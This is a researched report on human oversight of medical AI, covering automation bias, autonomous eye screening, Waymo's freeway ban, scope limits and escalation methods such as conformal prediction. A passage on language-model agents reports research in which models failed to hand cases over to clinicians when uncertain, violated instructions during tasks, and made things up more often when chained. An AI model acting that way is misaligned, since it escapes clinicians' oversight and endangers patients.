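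Other experiments found an effect in the same direction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. Non-specialists and junior trainees are more likely to agree with wrong outputs. A randomised study in the psychologists' review found the same bias in physicians who used an advanced language model for diagnosis.

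However, clinicians do not always copy what the AI gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, in which researchers compared physicians' notes on patients who had used a chatbot with notes on patients who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This suggests that physicians were not copying the chatbot's output wholesale. But the researchers did not plant wrong advice, so the trial provides little evidence about how physicians would respond to a convincing error.

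### Loss of skill

A reviewer's ability to catch errors may also decline over time if the AI does most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The share of these patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

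The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. It is also unclear whether the doctors had lost skill or had become less attentive when the software was off. Either would be a problem for a hospital that relies on its doctors to notice what the software misses.

Skill loss is a problem for both sides of the debate about human review. It suggests that reviewers will get worse at catching errors, which weakens the case for keeping them. But physicians who no longer see the cases would presumably lose skill faster, and a hospital needs people who can do the work when the software fails. Emanuel, who expects AI to take over many clinical tasks, concedes in the interview Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026) that health systems will need skilled doctors during power cuts and cyberattacks.

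### The case for AI without a reviewer

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026) makes the strongest published case that physicians should stop checking some AI decisions. Emanuel wrote it with Neal Khosla, Vinod Khosla and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks, and that once it is consistently better at a task, a physician who corrects it will probably make care worse. They expect AI to be ready to work autonomously in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

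Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who finds the essay's central claim plausible, replies that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. If so, that is a reason to read all of those essays more carefully.

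Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) describe the main studies the essay cites. AMIE is a Google system that interviews patients, and o3 is an OpenAI model from 2025.

| Task | AI | Physicians | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | AMIE: favourable ratings for eliciting symptoms in 97% of cases | 50% | Simulated patients |
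| Diagnosis | o3: correct diagnosis ranked first in 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of 302 of those cases | Past complex cases |
| Choosing tests | Microsoft's system: about four times as many correct diagnoses, at 19% lower cost | Worked without colleagues, books or the internet | 56 simulated cases |
| Choosing treatment | AMIE: appropriate in 90% of cases | 37% | Simulated patients |
| Managing chronic disease | Voice-based AI: best insulin dose after a median of 15 days | More than 56 days | Patients with type 2 diabetes |

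Only the insulin trial tested the AI's decisions on patients under treatment, and blood glucose gives software unusually quick feedback.

The essay's choice of studies also deserves some scepticism. The essay sets aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. As epocrates points out, newer models have since replaced GPT-4 and o3 too. But a model's age is a better reason to discount a poor result than a good one, because a newer model will probably do at least as well. The essay also acknowledges a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features.

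### Does adding a physician make AI worse?

The claim about reviewers rests mainly on research into teams of people and AI. A 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Teams did better than people or AI alone when the people were better than the AI, but significantly worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. This finding is weaker, because a physician who adds nothing wastes time but does not harm patients.

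The essay cites a trial in which researchers gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, and that the difference was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that such results contradict a basic expectation in medical informatics, that people do better when they work with a computer.

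But consulting a model is different from reviewing its output. The physicians in the trial could ask the model anything and ignore its answers. They were not given a finished AI diagnosis to approve or reject, so the trial measured neither *s* nor *f*. How much a model helps physicians also seems to depend on how they use it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks, and other work that suggests larger benefits with training or a more collaborative workflow.

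According to the essay, physicians make things worse because of skill loss and algorithm aversion, the tendency to override advice from software even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject find this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The same doctor can have both algorithm aversion and automation bias, though the two may seem contradictory. Automation bias makes the doctor accept wrong outputs, which lowers *s*, and algorithm aversion makes the doctor reject correct ones, which raises *f*.

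Emanuel's argument is close to the break-even condition. He told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. The arithmetic supports him. With an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors must overturn fewer than about one in 1,700 correct outputs to reduce the total number of errors, and few people overturn correct outputs that rarely. However, the best AI results on difficult diagnoses are still far below 99.9%.

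### Microsoft's simulated cases

Microsoft published the strongest of these results in *Science* in October 2026 and announced them under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its system, MAI-DxO, works through a case step by step instead of receiving all the facts at once. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the test works.

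The researchers turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The AI or physician starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to a diagnosis. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case and reveals a finding only when asked. If a requested test is not in the article, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the rest of the case, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if any difference would barely change the patient's treatment.

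MAI-DxO uses a language model to play five doctors who debate before each step. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks the panel's work for consistency.

The simulation seems to work as designed. Physicians examined 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic, and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. Physicians who graded a sample of diagnoses mostly agreed with the AI judge, and when they disagreed, the judge had usually been too strict.

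EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the October results:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Complex journal cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The earlier version was criticized because physicians had to work without references. In the new results, references raised the physicians' score by 14 percentage points, but the system still scored 47 points higher. The gap was smaller on more typical cases but still large, at 33 points. However, Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists.

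The study supports the claim that AI can outperform a generalist at diagnosis, but not that a reviewer makes the AI worse, because the reported comparison is between AI alone and physicians alone. The AI misdiagnosed 17% of the complex cases. A physician who reviewed its diagnoses and caught only 30% of those errors would still improve the results, provided that they overturned fewer than about 6% of the correct diagnoses. It is unclear whether generalists could do this, since someone who solves 36% of such cases might miss many wrong answers and reject many right ones.

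Simulated cases may also remove the errors that a physician is best placed to catch. In the benchmark, each published case accurately reports the findings of a physical examination. In a clinic, the patient may forget to mention a drug, or the record may contain a mistake copied from an old note. A reader commenting on Prasad's post argues that physicians seem to add nothing in such studies because experts have already assembled and checked the case, leaving nothing to correct. A physician who examines the patient has information that the AI lacks, but loses that advantage when both read the same text. The argument is plausible but needs testing, and AI systems may get better at questioning patients and spotting contradictions in the record.

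In another study in *Science*, OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks that included real emergency department cases. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), which describes the study, recommends using such models for second opinions until prospective studies confirm the results. Microsoft plans a prospective study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the study will test how well the tool can triage patients in emergency department waiting rooms.

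### Replies to the essay

The American Medical Association's reply is mainly about the role of doctors. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that simply performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. The association's new framework for physicians lists human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology among their lasting duties. This is a fair point about medicine as a whole, but it does not rebut a claim about five cognitive tasks. A patient could want a human doctor to explain the diagnosis and still be better off if the doctor did not change it.

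The hospital physician Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, raises a more damaging objection, which is that most of the studies in the essay measure processes, such as following a guideline, rather than outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. Decades of research on quality have shown that improving a measurable process does not necessarily improve care. Ranji points to a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a decision-support system that used a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure, the main outcome.

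The Kenyan trial is a good reason to doubt that better diagnostic scores will make patients healthier. But it tested AI that advised clinicians, so we can't tell from it whether AI alone would have done better or worse. Emanuel could even cite it as another disappointing result for people working with AI.

The cardiologist Eric Topol similarly objects that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine. Emanuel largely accepts this. He told Southwick that few studies have tested AI in real clinical situations, and he blames this shortage on the lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment. The problem is circular, since regulators are unlikely to write such rules without evidence from patients.

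Bagci (2026), in the radiology commentary *Beyond autonomy*, argues that medicine needs AI teammates rather than AI doctors because people contribute accountability and judgement in unprecedented cases. Yet Bagci also cites research in which the accuracy of high-performing clinicians fell by almost half with AI support, because they deferred to the machine even when their first judgement was right. This finding supports changing how the team works, for example by having clinicians record their own view before they see the AI's, but it also gives some support to people who would rather have no team at all. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, also doubts that clinicians can serve as a failsafe, and objects that relying on them shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

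The essay makes an exception for radiology, where it predicts that people and AI will work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. This follows from its general rule that teams help when the people are better than the AI. But being better on average does not protect radiologists from bad advice. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

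## Limiting which tasks and cases the AI may handle

A clinic that stops reviewing every AI output can recover some of the lost safety by setting a scope limit. This is a rule, fixed in advance, on which patients, tasks, drugs or conditions the AI may handle, with people handling the rest.

Limiting which patients an AI handles makes the remaining cases safer only if the excluded cases are riskier than the rest. In the earlier example, an AI sent out 9,415 prescription renewals, ten of them unsafe. Suppose six of the ten went to patients over 75, who received 2,000 of the renewals. If the clinic excluded that age group, four unsafe renewals would remain among 7,415, or about one in 1,850 instead of one in 940. Excluding 2,000 renewals at random would remove about two unsafe ones and leave the rate roughly unchanged.

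### Patients, inputs, actions and expiry

The clinic could limit the renewal system in four ways:

| Limit on | Example | Error it prevents | What the system has to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Only adults under 75 on an unchanged dose for a year | Renewing for people whose condition is changing, or on whom nobody has tested the AI | Age, pregnancy, a recent hospital stay |
| Inputs | Only with a kidney test from the past 12 months | Deciding from old, missing or unreadable data | The date and quality of the test |
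| Actions | Renew or hold, but never change the drug or dose | A wrong dose or an unsuitable new drug | Nothing, if the link to the pharmacy accepts only renewals |
| Duration | Three renewals per patient, then a doctor decides | The same mistake repeating for years | The number of renewals so far |

Limits on what the AI may do are the most dependable, because ordinary software can enforce them whatever the AI produces. Utah's renewal pilot, for example, has a list of permitted drugs. Limits on which patients the AI may handle are weaker, because they depend on the patient's record being complete. If pregnancy should exclude a patient but she hasn't told the clinic she is pregnant, the AI will treat her as eligible.

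An expiry rule limits how long a mistake can continue, but doesn't prevent the first one. If the AI overlooks the same kidney problem every time, a patient who gets three months' supply per renewal could take an unsafe drug for nine months before a doctor reviews the case. The clinic could also let the AI's whole permission expire after a year, so that someone has to check whether the evidence still applies to the current patients and software.

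### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, which can lead to blindness if nobody treats it. Screening works well, but many patients skip it. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that reads photographs of the retina in an ordinary doctor's office. It was the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to work without a clinician also interpreting the image. The system, which its maker now sells as LumineticsCore, has limits at every step:

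1. Staff check that the patient is eligible. The authorisation covers adults of 22 or older who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy.
2. They take two photographs of each eye with one particular camera. A separate algorithm checks the focus, colour, exposure and field of view, and asks for another attempt if the images are poor. After three failed attempts, the staff widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try again.
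3. If the images are good enough, the system gives one of two results. According to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), these are to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to screen again in 12 months.
4. An eye specialist examines the patients whom the system refers and decides on any treatment.

Clinics differ in what they do when the photographs stay poor. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes how Johns Hopkins sends patients without a usable result to the eye clinic, along with those who test positive. This is the safer default, since the AI can then send a patient home only after a clear negative result.

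The narrow set of actions also limits the harm from mistakes. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit to a specialist. A missed case is more serious, but the patient should get another test in a year, if they come back for it.

### The trial behind the 2018 authorisation

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2017 test of IDx-DR on patients at ten US primary care practices. The maker, IDx, funded the trial, but a contractor locked the software and kept the company away from it until the data were final. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye before took the photographs after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider images and cross-sectional scans of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre graded them.

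The trial enrolled 900 people, and 852 of them had a complete grading to compare with the AI's result:

| AI result | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Screen again in 12 months | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Images not good enough | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| Total | 208 | 644 | 852 |

Among patients with usable images, the researchers estimated a sensitivity of 87.2% (target 85%) and a specificity of 90.7% (target 82.5%). The confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be a little below the target. Coverage, the share of cases the AI completed without passing them on, was 68% (581 of 852).

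About one in 23 of the patients whom the AI cleared had disease that it should have referred. The proportion would probably be lower in an ordinary clinic, because the researchers deliberately recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes. Most of the missed cases were also less urgent. The photographs showed sight-threatening disease in 38 patients, and the AI referred 37 of them. Adding cross-sectional scans, which reveal swelling that may not show in a photograph, raised the number of such patients to 51, of whom the AI referred 47.

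The usual alternative, an examination by an ophthalmologist, also missed cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly caught between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Patients who never go to a specialist don't get examined.

A system with a narrow scope can also miss signs of other diseases. In the trial, the AI did not refer six of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with changes that can signal macular degeneration. These don't count as errors, because the system looks only for diabetic eye disease, but a specialist might have noticed them. A patient who hears that the test was negative could easily conclude that their eyes are healthy.

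### When the AI does not recognise a bad image

*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a limit on inputs can fail. At a community health centre in the Indian state of Punjab, the researchers connected a different AI system to a low-cost camera and photographed 686 eyes. Human graders judged 50 of the eyes impossible to grade. The AI rejected four of those 50 and graded the other 46, including all 21 that had cataracts, which cloud the image.

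Like IDx-DR, that system was supposed to refuse images that it could not read, but it refused 8% of them. A buyer would not have learned this by asking only whether the product checked image quality.

A check that is too strict also causes problems. The review *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* describes a clinic where the AI marked 36% of images as ungradable, compared with only 16% for an ophthalmologist. If every rejected image leads to a referral, a check this strict sends many patients to the eye clinic unnecessarily.

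Performance can also change when a clinic uses a different camera or sees different patients. An FDA-authorised system was withdrawn early from Duggal and colleagues' study because its specificity on the local images was low. The cause is unclear, but the result is a good reason to name the camera in the authorisation. *Barriers and Enablers* cites an Australian study in which an AI trained on images from a Chinese population had lower specificity for Aboriginal patients than for others.

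The scope also includes referral, because the AI can protect patients only by sending them to a specialist. In Punjab, only nine of the 64 patients who received a referral are known to have acted on it, and five of them went to facilities without eye services. Harvest season was the most common reason for not going.

### What a narrow scope saves

A randomised trial at an eye hospital in Bangladesh measured how much specialist time the same American system could free (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*). Eligible patients had the AI examination on all 105 clinic days in the trial. On 51 days, chosen at random, patients with a negative result could go home without seeing a specialist, while on the other 54 all patients saw one.

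On the AI days, the clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour, 40% more than the 1.14 on the other days. The specialists themselves saw about 1.12 of these patients per hour on both kinds of day, so the whole gain came from the 331 patients whom the AI sent home.

The researchers' model shows how the scope limits the saving. If α is the share of patients who are eligible and γ is the share of eligible patients who still need a specialist, the AI completes this share of cases:

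α(1 − γ)

On the AI days, 494 of 1,189 patients with diabetes were eligible (α = 0.42), and 163 of the 494 still needed a specialist (γ = 0.33). The AI therefore completed 67% of the visits it was allowed to handle, but 28% of visits by patients with diabetes and 11% of all clinic visits. A hospital that heard only the 67% figure might greatly overestimate how many visits the AI would complete.

Widening the scope would raise α, but it would probably raise γ too. The rules excluded people with known retinopathy, blurred vision or earlier retinal surgery, who are more likely to need a specialist anyway. A wider scope also needs more evidence. To test one diagnosis, the 2018 trial planned for about 149 patients with retinopathy and 682 without. To add glaucoma, the maker would presumably need a similar number of people with glaucoma, but the trial included only 11 with any suspicious sign of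 it.

In the Bangladesh trial, specialists saw sicker patients on the days when the AI was used. Their patients' average score for the severity of eye disease was 2.80 on those days and 1.06 on the others. Some of the difference arose because the AI sent healthy people home, and a healthy eye scores zero. But a clinic that plans its appointments around the old mix of patients may find that they overrun. The three specialists in the trial didn't seem to mind the change, and all agreed that the AI saved time and let them concentrate on the right patients.

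There were only three of them, though, at one hospital, and several conditions favoured the AI. The clinic had no fixed appointments and more patients than it could see, so when a negative result freed time, another patient could use it immediately. In a clinic with a fixed schedule, the specialist might just finish early. Some of the researchers also had ties to Digital Diagnostics, which makes the system.

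### Few clinics use it

Eight years after the authorisation, autonomous eye screening seems to be technically mature but little used. Three systems have FDA clearance, according to Retinal Physician's 2026 review, *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Yet in an analysis of nearly five million US patients with diabetes, clinics billed for AI screening about 58 times per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 59 times in 2023, as Hutton (2024) reports in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*. Use of older remote imaging, in which a person reads the photographs, nearly tripled over the same period.

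These data end in 2023 and miss some examinations, since only 4% of the patients had any eye imaging on record over five years. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but a clinic can own the software and hardly use it. In December 2025, Eyes On Eyecare (2025) still described real-world uptake as minimal. The billing analysis attributes the low uptake to cost, lack of awareness and the difficulty of fitting the system into a clinic's routine, and does not list accuracy as a reason.

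The case for AI eye screening is strongest where patients would otherwise go without a test. Retinal Physician cites a randomised trial of young people with diabetes in which everyone offered AI screening at their regular clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those given a standard referral. At Johns Hopkins, Leong and colleagues found that more African-American patients reached specialist eye care after primary care clinics introduced AI screening, though they call their analysis exploratory.

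Countries with national screening programmes mostly still rely on human graders. The best evidence on what AI could do there comes from a comparison of eight systems on about 200,000 routine screening visits in London, which Retinal Physician also describes. All eight caught at least 95.8% of the most advanced cases, about as good as or better than the 96.4% that human graders caught. But they flagged anywhere from 4.3% to 61.4% of healthy people, so two products with the same scope and similar safety can save very different amounts of work. Across England, the best system would remove 77% of visits from the graders' queue and the worst 26%.

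### Driverless cars and the freeway restriction

Driverless cars are also limited to certain conditions, which engineers call the car's operational design domain and typically define by area, type of road, weather and speed. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, carried passengers on freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas before November 2026.

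Inside the domain, Waymo's cars drive without a person approving each manoeuvre. When a car's software can't determine how to proceed, it may send a request to a remote worker, who answers a question or suggests a path while the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. This is the equivalent of referring a patient to a specialist, and like a referral, it only helps if the problem has been detected.

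Waymo's overall safety record is good. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Even so, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted.

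The safety record is compatible with the ban, because an average over 270 million miles is weak evidence of how the cars handle a rare situation such as a closed freeway lane at night, just as an AI's overall sensitivity is weak evidence of how well it works for patients with cataracts. The company was allowed to operate on freeways, but driving on a freeway with cones across it is a different task from driving on the open freeway shown on the map, and the cones can appear overnight. The limit depended on the cars to detect the difference, which some of them failed to do.

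The department responded by barring Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways. This limit is cruder but much easier to enforce, because even a car that may misidentify a row of cones can always detect whether it is on a freeway. It also rules out the many freeway journeys that pass no roadworks. The restriction covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will stay until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that testing with trained specialists continues, so the company can still gather evidence for regaining permission.

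Safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California twice in 2026, so the return to service after the first halt looks premature in hindsight. But regulators found out quickly, because a taxi in a construction site is easy to notice and a video of one incident spread online.

### Can a language model stay within a narrow use?

Most of the newer AI agents in healthcare rely on general-purpose language models, and hospitals confine them even more tightly than eye-screening AI. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States in late 2025, mostly researchers and developers, with some clinicians. Nearly all said that current systems need continuous human oversight, and one called the systems "0% autonomous".

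AI has screened eyes without a clinician's review since 2018, so the researchers are wrong to conclude that no medical AI is fully autonomous in clinical care. The people they interviewed were probably thinking of language-model agents, for which the conclusion was more accurate at the time.

The agents in the study mostly handle notes, billing, scheduling and insurers' approvals for treatment. One participant said that start-ups choose such work because a mistake does little harm. A more clinical assistant helps to program brain stimulation devices. It cuts the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, but the clinician still reviews the settings. In these cases, the narrow scope adds to human review rather than replacing it.

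To drop the review, a hospital would need to trust the scope limit by itself. This is harder with a language model than with an eye-screening system like IDx-DR, which has no way to comment on a patient's chest pain. A language model told to discuss only prescription renewals can still produce text about anything. If a patient asking for more tablets mentions that they have been getting dizzy, the model has to recognise that this is no longer a routine renewal and pass the patient to a person.

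Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research that gives some reason for doubt. In one evaluation, capable models often failed to hand over to a clinician when they were uncertain. In another, some agents violated instructions while completing their tasks. Combining narrow agents doesn't guarantee a reliable system either. Agents that rarely made things up when tested alone did so at rates approaching 14% once researchers linked them in a chain, because later agents built on earlier mistakes. Newer models may well do better on all of these tests.

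Inconsistent answers are another difficulty. One participant described asking a system several times which clinical trials a patient could join, and getting four trials on some attempts and none on others. The 2018 eye trial could support an authorisation because it tested locked software with a fixed set of results. If the same question can produce different answers, testers have to ask it many times to learn how often the system leaves its scope.

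Hospitals can limit what a language model does, even if they can't fully limit what it writes. If the pharmacy link accepts only renewals of listed drugs at the existing dose, the model can't change the prescribed dose, much as an insulin pump can cap the dose whatever its algorithm calculates. But the model could still lead a patient to take the wrong dose by telling them "you can take two today". The hospital could allow only replies that a doctor has written in advance, but patients would then be unable to ask their own questions, which is often the reason for using a language model.

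## Passing uncertain cases to a person

A scope limit sorts cases by facts the clinic can list in advance, such as the patient's age or the drug, but some of the cases it allows will still be hard. For example, a 60-year-old on an unchanged dose may have a kidney test result slightly worse than last year's. Escalation means passing a case like this to a person, who decides it.

Most systems that escalate uncertain cases work in four steps:

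1. The system produces an answer and a score for how likely the answer is to be wrong. An image classifier gives such a number as part of its output. With a language model, developers can use the probabilities it assigned to its words, ask it how confident it is, or put the same question to it several times and count how often the answers agree.
2. The developer turns the score into an error rate by looking at past cases with known answers. If 2% of the answers with a certain score were wrong, that score means a 2% chance of error. This is called calibration, and without it a "99% confident" answer may be wrong far more than 1% of the time.
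3. The software compares the chance of error with a threshold that the clinic has fixed in advance.
4. Below the threshold, the AI completes the case. Above it, the case goes to a person.

Some systems escalate only when they have no answer. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India. It sends questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.

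### Coverage and errors

In the earlier example, the AI held 585 of 10,000 prescription requests for a doctor and renewed the other 9,415, ten of them unsafely. Its coverage, the share of cases it completed without escalation, was 94%, and its error rate among completed cases was about 0.11%. If the clinic moves the threshold, both numbers change. The second row below is the original example, and the other rows are invented in the same spirit:

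| Requests held for a doctor | Coverage | Unsafe renewals sent out | Error rate among completed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98% | 40 | 0.41% |
| 585 | 94% | 10 | 0.11% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 2 | 0.04% |

Each step down the table requires more extra reviews and prevents fewer additional unsafe renewals. Holding 585 requests instead of 200 prevents 30 more unsafe renewals, or one for about every 13 extra reviews. Holding 2,000 instead of 585 prevents another six, or one for about every 236 extra reviews. The last step prevents two more, or one for every 1,500 extra reviews.

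The error rate among completed cases leaves out the doctor's mistakes. If κ is the coverage, ε the error rate among completed cases and h the doctor's error rate on escalated ones, the residual error rate is:

κ·ε + (1 − κ)·h

If the doctor gets 1% of the held requests wrong, holding 585 leads to about 16 wrong decisions in total, ten by the AI and six by the doctor. Holding 2,000 leads to about 24, four by the AI and 20 by the doctor. Most of the doctor's mistakes would probably be needless refusals, which do less harm than unsafe renewals, but escalating more cases can still increase the total number of mistakes.

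### When a case is worth escalating

A clinic can work out the threshold by comparing the expected cost of the two options. Let p be the AI's chance of error on a case, h the person's chance of error on the same case, H the harm of an error and c the cost of the review, with H and c in the same units. If the AI completes the case, the expected harm is p·H. If a person decides it, the clinic pays c for certain, and the person may still be wrong, which adds h·H. The clinic should therefore escalate when:

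p·H > c + h·H

Dividing by H gives the threshold directly:

p > c/H + h

Suppose an error does as much harm as losing 500 minutes of staff time, and a person takes five minutes to review a case. If the reviewer never errs, the clinic should escalate every case in which the AI's chance of error is above 1%. If the reviewer errs 1% of the time, the threshold rises to 2%.

The clinic can use the same rule to decide how far down the table to go. The first step adds 385 requests, of which 30 (7.8%) are unsafe, so reviewing them is easily worthwhile. The second step adds 1,415, of which only 0.4% are unsafe, which is below even the 1% threshold. If an unsafe renewal did 5,000 minutes' worth of harm, the threshold for a perfect reviewer would be 0.1%, and the second step would be worthwhile. The third still wouldn't be, because only about 0.07% of its 3,000 requests are unsafe.

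A high H lowers the threshold, but never below h. If a person gets 1% of such cases wrong, and those errors are as harmful as the AI's, it makes no sense to escalate a case that the AI has a 0.5% chance of getting wrong, however harmful an error would be. If the person's errors are less harmful, such as needless refusals, the clinic can use a smaller harm in the last term and escalate more cases.

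H is the hardest number to set. Staff can estimate how long it takes to correct a wrong prescription, but expressing kidney damage in minutes requires a moral judgement, and two reasonable clinics could choose values that differ by a factor of ten.

### Learning to defer

The rule depends on the difference between the AI's chance of error and the person's, while a simple threshold uses only the AI's. If c/H is 1%, a case in which the AI has a 10% chance of error and the doctor 9.5% is not worth escalating, because the doctor would hardly do better. A case in which the AI has a 3% chance and the doctor 0.5% is worth escalating, because the difference of 2.5 percentage points is above 1%. A system that escalates the cases where the AI is most likely to err would wrongly rank the first case above the second.

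Learning to defer is a family of methods that try to predict whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right about a case. The developer collects past cases that include the AI's output, the clinician's decision and the right answer, and trains software on them to make this prediction. In breast screening, for example, the software might learn that radiologists do better than the AI in a middle band of the AI's scores and worse outside it.

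A well-known example is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues at Google described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It uses an existing AI's score to decide whether to rely on the AI or on the clinicians. On past mammograms from a UK screening programme, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than two radiologists with arbitration, missed no more cancers and cut the clinicians' work by 66%. The researchers already had the outcomes for these scans, so the test did not affect anyone's care.

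The method needs a record of how people decided the same cases, which many hospitals don't have. The record also goes out of date. If the best radiologist leaves, the team's performance changes, and it may also change once the radiologists see only difficult scans. Software trained on the old record would keep deferring cases based on how the radiologists used to perform.

### Conformal methods

Conformal methods set the threshold so that it comes with a statistical guarantee. In the simplest version, the system gives a set of possible answers instead of one:

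1. The developer takes, say, 999 past cases that the AI did not train on and that have known answers.
2. For each case, the developer calculates how badly the AI's output fitted the right answer, for example one minus the probability that the AI gave it.
3. The developer sorts these 999 scores from smallest to largest. For a 95% guarantee, the cut-off is the 950th.
4. For a new patient, the system keeps every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

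The AI's set of possible answers will contain the right one at least 95% of the time. A hospital can let the AI complete a case when the set contains a single answer, and pass the case to a person when the set contains several answers or none. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but a bad model will produce large sets, so the hospital will have to pass nearly every case to a person.

The main assumption is that the new patients and the 999 old ones are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same population, so that nobody could tell from the data which case came last. A new scanner, a new clinic or a flu season can break this assumption. When that happens, the software keeps producing sets, and nothing in them shows that the guarantee no longer holds.

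Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all patients, including those whose cases are escalated. The set of answers could contain the right one for 97% of adults but only 60% of children if few of the patients are children. Or suppose that out of 10,000 patients, 6,000 get a single answer and 500 get a set without the right answer. If all 500 are among the 6,000, the AI is wrong in 8.3% of the cases it completes, even though the 95% guarantee still holds.

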